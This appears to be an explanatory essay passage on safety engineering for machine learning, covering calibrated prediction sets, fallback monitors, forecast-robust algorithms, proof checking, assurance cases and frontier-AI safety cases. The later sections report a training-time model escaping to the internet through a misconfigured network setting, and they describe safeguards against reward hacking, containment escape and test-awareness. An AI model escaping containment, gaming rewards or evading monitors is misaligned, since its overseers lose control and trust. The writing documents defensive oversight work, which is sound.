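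Distribution shift removes even the average guarantee. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight prediction tasks from one company-records dataset, such as predicting a customer's payment terms. The training records predated February 2020, the calibration records came from the next six months, and the test records came from after July 2020, well into the Covid-19 pandemic. The prediction sets were meant to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. The hit rate fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by more than 70 on three others. Standard checks for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks but did not indicate which ones would fail. On the worst tasks, the models became more confident as they made more errors, so a small prediction set did not mean the prediction was reliable. The results show that a system with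 a valid 90% guarantee can lose most of that coverage, though eight tasks from one dataset cannot show how common such collapses are.

Engineers can correct for some kinds of shift. If the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, they can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) notes that this restores the average guarantee but does not make the sets reliable for each kind of input. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrate with unlabelled data from the new setting. In image tests, their method recovers part of the lost coverage but produces larger sets.

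The National Academies' agenda calls for a general method for expressing uncertainty in this kind of safeguard and another for calibrating the result. A list of labels is easy to define, but a car has to predict the future paths of every cyclist and pedestrian around it, and the National Academies say that each new problem seems to need its own way of expressing uncertainty. Driving has the advantage that a pedestrian's actual path is known within seconds of the prediction, so engineers can keep recalibrating while the system runs.

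### Handing over to a simple controller

A car that cannot tell whether there is a pedestrian ahead must still act, and the safest action is often simple enough to analyse completely. Engineers can let a learned controller drive and add a *monitor* that hands over to a basic braking program when danger is near. The proof then covers the monitor's rule and the braking program, but not the learned controller.

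For a car moving at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a,

stopping distance = v·t + v² / 2a

At 14 metres a second (about 50 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 7 + 14 = 21 metres to stop. If the monitor hands over while a stationary obstacle is more than 21 metres away, the car stops in time, whatever the learned controller would have done. The carmaker can then use a controller trained by trial and error, which the National Academies say can be highly effective but may behave unstably and crash.

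Engineers used similar arrangements long before neural networks were common. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs controlled the wing flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected, and the crew could continue the flight and land using backup procedures. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two signalling programs turned the signals red. Neither arrangement reacts if its two programs make the same mistake, and each needs a safe state to fall back on. Stopping works for a train, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger.

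The proof also depends on physical assumptions. On ice, with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the same car needs 7 + 49 = 56 metres, so a monitor set for dry roads would hand over much too late. More generally, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) state in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that a safety mechanism can act only while the signal it needs is available and the action is still reversible.

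The signal is usually the weak point. If the monitor gets its distances from the same detector that missed the pedestrian, it will not act. The National Academies call for additional detectors that identify unfamiliar objects or detect when the car has left the conditions it was designed for, such as motorways by day in good weather. But these detectors often rely on machine learning too, and they also make mistakes. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may not distinguish a new kind of vehicle from a familiar one. The National Academies conclude that nobody can fully check the assumptions behind such detectors before the system is in use.

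Making the monitor more sensitive also causes more false alarms. If it checks ten times a second and one check in 1,000 is a false alarm, the car brakes for no reason about 36 times an hour. Reducing that to once in 100 hours requires a false-alarm rate of about one in 3.6 million checks, and a monitor tuned to that rate will miss more real dangers. Partial responses ease the trade-off. When the car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that it slow down and move closer, which allows more time and gives the camera a better view.

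### Using a forecast without depending on it

Each safeguard described so far can lose its guarantee when conditions change. *Algorithms with predictions*, also called learning-augmented algorithms, are decision rules that use a forecast and keep a guarantee however wrong the forecast is.

The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, and does not know how long the season will last. A skier who knew would buy on the first day if the season lasted 100 days or more, and rent otherwise. The cost of that choice is the *optimum*. A skier with no forecast can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100, which never costs more than twice the optimum. A skier who blindly trusts a forecast may do far worse. If they buy on the first day and the season lasts only one day, they pay 100 times the optimum.

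Purohit and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2018. The skier chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is for 100 days or more, the skier buys on day 100 × λ. If it is for fewer, the skier waits until day 100 / λ to buy. Zhao and colleagues explain that the skier pays at most 1 + λ times the optimum if the forecast is exactly right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times however wrong it is. With λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 or day 200, and the two limits are 1.5 and 3 times the optimum.

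| Forecast | Actual season | What the skier does | Cost | Optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 100 days or more | Rents for 49 days, then buys | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 days | Rents for 49 days, then buys | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 days | Under 100 days | Rents throughout | 1 a day | 1 a day | 1 |
| Under 100 days | 200 days or more | Rents for 199 days, then buys | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

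If the forecast is only slightly wrong, the limit on the ratio falls in between. For a forecast of 120 days and a season of 90, the formula gives a limit of 2.17. The skier actually pays 149 instead of 90, a ratio of 1.66.

These guarantees require no test set and no assumption about next year's snow. But with λ = 0.5, a skier with a perfect forecast may still pay up to 1.5 times the optimum, and one with a bad forecast may pay up to three times the optimum instead of twice. With λ = 0.1, the limits are 1.1 and 11. For large purchase prices, no rule without random choices can lower both limits at once. Judged by the guarantees alone, using the forecast with λ = 0.5 is worthwhile if it is right more than two-thirds of the time.

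The skier has to choose λ before knowing how good the forecast is, and the theorem does not include the cost of producing the forecast. The guarantees also do not automatically carry over when one system feeds another, because the first system's output changes the problem the second has to solve. Zhao and colleagues give a condition under which guarantees can be combined when the components' costs add up to the total. If two components each stay within three times their own optimum, and those optima sum to at most twice the whole system's optimum, the system stays within six times its optimum.

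The approach suits problems in which a bad decision wastes money or time, such as deciding what a computer should keep in fast memory. It offers little to the pedestrian detector, since a guarantee of "at most three times the unavoidable number of collisions" is no help when the unavoidable number is zero. The forecast must also have a measurable error, so written advice from a language model gets no guarantee until someone turns it into a number or another defined quantity.

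### Checking the answer instead of the model

In some problems, a bad prediction makes the computation slower but doesn't change the answer. Zhao and colleagues describe methods for matching problems, such as assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, that start from a learned guess and repair it until the solution is exactly optimal.

Machine-checked proofs use a similar division of labour. Lean is a language for writing mathematics in such detail that a computer can check every step. A language model can propose a proof by any means, including guesswork, and Lean accepts it only if each step follows from the rules. An accepted proof is therefore guaranteed to establish the statement as written in Lean, however often the model is wrong. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, the user needs about 20 attempts on average. If none succeeds, the user gets no answer rather than a wrong one.

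Repeated attempts also do less damage with a proof checker than on a leaderboard. The best score from a thousand tries at a test set is probably partly luck, but repeated tries can't make a false statement provable. A system that searches hard enough for accepted answers may still find one that exploits a bug in the checker. Lean limits this risk by keeping the amount of code that must be correct small.

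OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) made public 722 manuscripts written by a model that the company has not released. Many come with Lean proofs, and The Next Web reports OpenAI's warning that the results without them could contain errors. A mathematician mainly has to check that a Lean proof's formal statement means what the manuscript claims, but has to check the whole argument if there is no Lean proof. At a week for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take one person almost 14 years. Calculating the model's success rate would also require the number of problems it attempted.

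Programmers can use the same method for code by writing a specification and having the model produce both a program and a proof that the program meets it. This could catch errors that testing misses. In the experiment with coding agents, 48 of the 69 programs passed 200 acceptance tests, but 21 of those 48 later failed on at least one of the million cases. A proof check against a complete specification would have rejected all 21. It could have accepted at most 27 of the 69 programs, or 39%, and fewer if the agents had been unable to write the proofs.

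A complete specification is hard to write, though. "The output list is in order" looks like a specification for a sorting program, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A specification can also fail to match how the machine computes. Comparing cosines could have been proved correct in exact arithmetic, but in the 1986 experiment that shortcut caused between 71 and 206 failures per million cases in the affected versions. Ron and colleagues found that the experiment's specification also leaves open which of two ways the program should use to measure an angle, and the two give different answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds.

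The National Academies propose a "trust but verify" approach for large language models, which are too big for existing verification methods. One way to do this for mathematics and well-specified code is to check each output. This does not help with the pedestrian detector, which has no specification to check outputs against.

### The National Academies' research agenda

The agenda lists ten gaps between machine learning and safety engineering. Besides better ways to express and calibrate uncertainty, it calls for tools to specify and collect training data, more public datasets from safety-critical uses, new learning algorithms, methods to prevent shortcut learning and explain predictions, and progress in verification, evaluation and safety metrics.

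Much of it depends on dividing the conditions of use into *scenarios*, such as turning right across a crossing in the rain at night. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 1% at night. If 10% of encounters happen at night, the average miss rate is 0.19%. If a northern winter raises that share to 70%, the average rises to 0.73%. The average cannot exceed 1% for any mixture of day and night, so a limit on the miss rate in the worst scenario holds for every mixture.

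This would give conformal prediction some protection against shift. With 20 scenarios and 999 calibration images for each, the carmaker needs 19,980 labelled images, and the 99% guarantee then holds however much the frequency of each scenario changes. The guarantee does not cover a scenario that nobody listed, or a change within a listed scenario, such as a new kind of scooter at the crossing.

The National Academies want each public dataset to include how much harm an error could do in every scenario, so that researchers can train models to keep the risk (harm multiplied by probability) below a limit across a range of mixtures of scenarios. They warn that a single model for every mixture may be so conservative that it performs poorly. They expect better results from combining several models or switching between them as conditions change. Zhao and colleagues add that a guarantee for such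 switching has to include the switching cost.

The National Academies suggest checking whether a list of requirements is complete by having several teams write one independently, and they treat close agreement as an important sign that the requirements are valid. The 27 student programmers are a reason for caution, because people working separately can still overlook the same case. A scenario that appears on only one team's list is useful evidence that the other lists are incomplete, but agreement among all the lists is weaker evidence that nothing is missing.

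## Safety arguments built from tests, analysis and proof

A carmaker with a test score, a proof about its brakes and a backup radar still has to show that together they make the car safe enough to sell. Engineers of critical systems such as aircraft controls do this with an *assurance case*, an organised presentation of claims, evidence and argument (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*). When the main claim is about safety, they usually call it a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

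### Claims, evidence and doubts

The top claim states what the system must achieve and under what conditions. Narrower *sub-claims* support it, and engineers keep dividing these until each rests directly on evidence, such as a test result or a proof. Bloomfield and Rushby want the argument to be *indefeasible*, meaning that no remaining doubt could overturn it. Reviewers therefore look for doubts, and engineers answer each one with more evidence, a change to the design or a narrower claim.

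Before writing the case, engineers list the hazards, change the design to remove or reduce each one, and set requirements for the behaviour that safety depends on. They must then show that the specification meets those requirements, that the finished program matches the specification, and that nothing else in the system can do unacceptable harm. For the carmaker, this includes showing that a crash in the music player cannot delay the brakes. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, stating what the engineers assume about the system's surroundings is often the most error-prone part of the project.

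### A small case for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the car has two ways to stop for a pedestrian. A learned detector finds pedestrians in the camera images, and a simple backup program brakes when radar detects an obstacle close to the car's stopping distance. The carmaker's top claim is that on dry city streets by day, at up to 50 km/h, at most one in 100,000 encounters ends with the car hitting a pedestrian it had room to stop for.

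| Sub-claim | Evidence | Rests on | A doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of scenarios covers the encounters the car will meet | Lists from several teams, compared with accident records | Argument | Every team may have forgotten the same case |
| The learned detector misses at most one encounter in 1,000 | 3,000 fresh encounters without a miss | Measurement | The test streets may be easier than the streets in use |
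| The backup stops the car if the radar reports a stationary obstacle more than 21 metres away | The stopping-distance formula and a verified braking program | Proof | The brakes may be worn |
| The radar reports every pedestrian by that distance | Trials on a test track | Measurement | A parked van may hide the pedestrian's echo |
| The car stops driving itself when it rains | Trials of the rain sensor | Measurement | The road may stay wet after the rain ends |

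The detector's 97% score on photographs supports none of these rows directly, because the claims concern encounters.

The carmaker could address the doubt about worn brakes by having each car measure its own deceleration and take itself out of service if the result is too low. This adds a new claim, that the measurement is reliable. Limiting the top claim to dry streets also added a claim, which is in the last row of the table. The proof about braking holds only if the cars can brake as hard as it assumes, so in practice it depends on measurements too.

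### What understanding the design adds to a test

In commercial aviation, the figure of one in a billion is a failure rate per hour. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes, which gives a maximum rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

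A similar target could apply to cars. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. A tenfold improvement would cut that to about one, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 25 miles an hour. Bloomfield and Rushby give 4 × 10⁻⁷, apparently by mistake. They doubt the public would accept even a tenfold improvement, and quote a head of Volkswagen who said that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers there cause about ten times as many. A car a hundred times safer than human drivers would have to come close to the aviation target.

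Testing alone cannot confirm such rates, as Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993, yet regulators do certify aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers know a good deal about an aircraft system before they test it, and that this changes what a clean test shows. Suppose careful design and analysis have made them 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous fault. They then run it for n hours without a failure. If r is the failure rate the system would have if it did contain a fault, the probability that it runs for another m hours without failing is

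(0.95 + 0.05 · e^(−r(n + m))) / (0.95 + 0.05 · e^(−rn))

Nobody knows r, so *conservative Bayesian inference* uses the value that gives the worst answer. The table compares this answer with the prediction based only on knowing that the test was clean.

| Further running time | Chance of no failure, knowing only the test | Chance of no failure with 95% prior confidence, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the test | 50% | 98.7% |
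| 10 times as long | 9% | 96.4% |
| 1,000 times as long | 0.1% | 95.0% |

Bloomfield and Rushby use the middle row as a rule: with good prior assurance, n hours of testing without failure support about 10n hours of use. A maker that expects its fleet to run for 100,000 hours in the first year therefore needs 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies can complete in six weeks. If the first year passes without failure, it serves as the test for more hours of use in the second year, and so on.

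The engineers already had most of the confidence shown in the right-hand column before the test. If they should have been 80% confident instead of 95%, every figure in that column is too high. Even with the 95%, the middle row leaves up to a 3.6% chance of a failure in the first year, so a manufacturer whose product can kill people when it fails would want much stronger prior confidence.

A large neural network offers little basis for any such figure. Training sets its weights by experiment, and nobody can state and check why it behaves well, so Bloomfield and Rushby think this calculation may not be available for machine learning. They prefer to trust the learned part as little as possible and to guard it with simpler components, which they call the *dependability* perspective. The alternative, the *trustworthiness* perspective, relies on tests and analysis of the learned part itself. They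 accept that a self-driving car needs some of both, because even its guards must recognise other vehicles, and that usually takes machine learning.

### A tested channel beside one that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, show how to combine a test result with confidence in a simple design. Channel A is complex, and tests show that it fails on one demand in 1,000. Channel B is so simple that it may contain no faults at all, and after analysing it the engineers put the chance of any fault at 1%. Then

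Pr[both channels fail on a demand] ≤ Pr[A fails] × Pr[B contains a fault] = 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

The engineers can multiply these two probabilities because channel B either contains a fault or does not before any demand arrives, and a hard demand cannot change that. They could not do the same for six similar detectors that all perform poorly in fog. The bound is cautious because it assumes that a faulty B fails every time A does.

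By the rule of three, it would take 300,000 failure-free demands to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ through testing alone. Showing one in 1,000 for channel A takes 3,000. The argument that B is probably free of faults replaces the other 297,000 tests, if four assumptions hold:

- The demands used to test A resemble those it will meet in use.
- Either channel can bring the system to a safe state without the other.
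- A fault-free B does the right thing on every demand, so the requirement it was built to must itself be right.
- The engineers' doubts about the two figures are unrelated.

A shared mistake would violate the last assumption. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that both teams worked from the same wrong requirement and both channels will fail because of it, the bound becomes 0.001 + 0.999 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 990. This is a hundred times worse, and improving either channel alone would barely lower it. Littlewood and Rushby include a term for such shared doubts and separately analyse the harm a backup can do by acting when it should not, such as braking on an empty motorway.

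The carmaker cannot simply insert its own figures. Its braking program might be perfect, but the backup channel also includes a radar, which will sometimes miss a person beside a parked van. The result suits a reactor that shuts down when a temperature passes a limit better, because that condition is simple to define and measure.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want proof to carry far more of the argument. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an AI system should come with three things:

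- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, in a form others can check

An AI system might plan which generators a small electricity grid should run. In the world model, demand never exceeds 100 megawatts, each generator supplies 30, and at most one fails at a time. The specification requires that supply never fall below demand. If the AI proposes running four generators, the verifier rejects the plan, because one failure would leave only 90 megawatts. It accepts a plan to run five, because one failure would still leave 120. The proof does not depend on how the AI found the plan, so the planner can be a neural network that nobody understands.

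For systems that run over time, the proof may be a *certificate*, which is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller reduces the gap between a room's temperature and its target by at least half at every step. Checking that rule for a single step from any starting temperature proves that the gap shrinks towards zero, without simulating every possible day. AI can search for certificates in harder problems, as it does for Lean proofs.

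Critics object that the proof still depends on an unproved world model and specification. If a storm disables two of the five generators, supply falls to 90 megawatts and there is a blackout, even though the proof was correct. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs concern symbolic models, not the physical world, and that the AI threats people fear most are too complex to model accurately. A specification against causing disease, for instance, would need a model of human biology. Sanjit Seshia, one of the proposal's co-authors, raised the same difficulty in 2016 about rush-hour traffic.

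Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model need only cover the task at hand and can allow for many possibilities where engineers are unsure. The grid's model could allow for the failure of any two generators, in which case the AI would have to run six. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the updated thesis of a British research programme based on these ideas, adds that a monitor can check whether the world still behaves as the model predicts and switch to a backup controller if it does not. A specification can also limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, so it need not rule out every harm.

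These replies make the proposal more practical but do not fully answer the objection. Someone still has to decide that planning for two failed generators is enough, and Ammann accepts that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". But engineers can read and dispute a written assumption about generators, which they cannot do with a billion network weights. This helps most where good equations already exist, as they do for power grids, and least for an assistant that talks to millions of people.

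### The Safeguarded AI programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

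In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team for the programme's £18 million machine-learning strand. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would probably arrive soon without it. The money went instead to an open-source toolkit that helps AI agents write formal models, specifications and proofs.

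The programme also dropped a planned call for further projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that international agreement on gatekeepers is also now less likely to come in time to matter. ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

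Cybersecurity is a sensible place to test the method because software has exact rules, so the gap between model and world is smaller. An earlier American defence programme put formally verified software, including an operating-system core called seL4, on a piloted helicopter, where it withstood sustained attacks by testers. But success against hackers would be little evidence on the original question of whether anyone can write an adequate world model for a power grid or a clinical trial. Some of the first projects on physical systems are continuing, including one on drug supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

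### Safety cases for training the largest models

Companies that develop the most capable AI models are starting to use safety cases that don't rely on a formal world model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that these companies should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's commitment to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. At the time, Google DeepMind planned to have internal councils approve its response to warning signs.

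On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* made the more specific proposal that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult. Eight days before the proposal, a model in training had used a faulty network setting to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI had stopped training and testing its strongest models, a pause that IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports lasted 11 days.

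The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed safeguards in detail. Developers would clean the training tasks so that models do not earn rewards for cheating, attack their own containment to find gaps, and keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter. They would also track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Arranged as an assurance case, the main claims would look like this:

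| Sub-claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward misbehaviour | Checks of the training tasks and graders | Measurement for known tricks, argument for unknown ones |
| The model cannot get out of its test environment | Attacks by people and by other models | Measurement |
| Monitors notice misbehaviour | Trials of how much they catch | Measurement |
| Staff can stop a run in time | Automatic pauses and timed shutdowns | Measurement, and argument about how staff behave |
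| Together the safeguards are enough | Review by managers | Argument |

None of these rests on proof. The containment claim is the best candidate for a proof, since it concerns conventional software and ARIA is already funding work on it. Failed attacks show only that nobody has found a way out yet, as with the defences for image classifiers. But a configuration mistake allowed the September escape, so a proof would have prevented it only if the proof had covered the network's settings as well as the software.

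OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company also trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models attack the containment. IT之家 reports that a new control system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. A timed test can check that figure, but whether 35 seconds is soon enough depends on what the model could do in that time.

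People inside the company make the final judgement. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that under the September proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. For deployment, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

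OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that every developer should demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross agreed capability limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits would be based mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. The company's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but outsiders cannot verify them because the company calculated them with internal code.

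### Who checks the argument

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying this supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the U.S. government.

Apollo Research, one of the four, will do the work closest to reviewing an assurance case. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims that Apollo's team of six will examine over four months: that training did not encourage models to work secretly against their developers, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Transluce will receive safety-case documents and examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests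 cover what they should. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics say this is much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to staff. These limits matter to a safety case because staff often know about doubts that its writers left out. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

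Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI describes METR's task as narrower than the one METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) It also reports that in an earlier review, three outside researchers had only six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

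The assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce, however, may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz considers the four assessments worthwhile but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A law could eventually require such a check. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that California enacted two laws in September that create a framework for independent evaluations and audits of AI systems.
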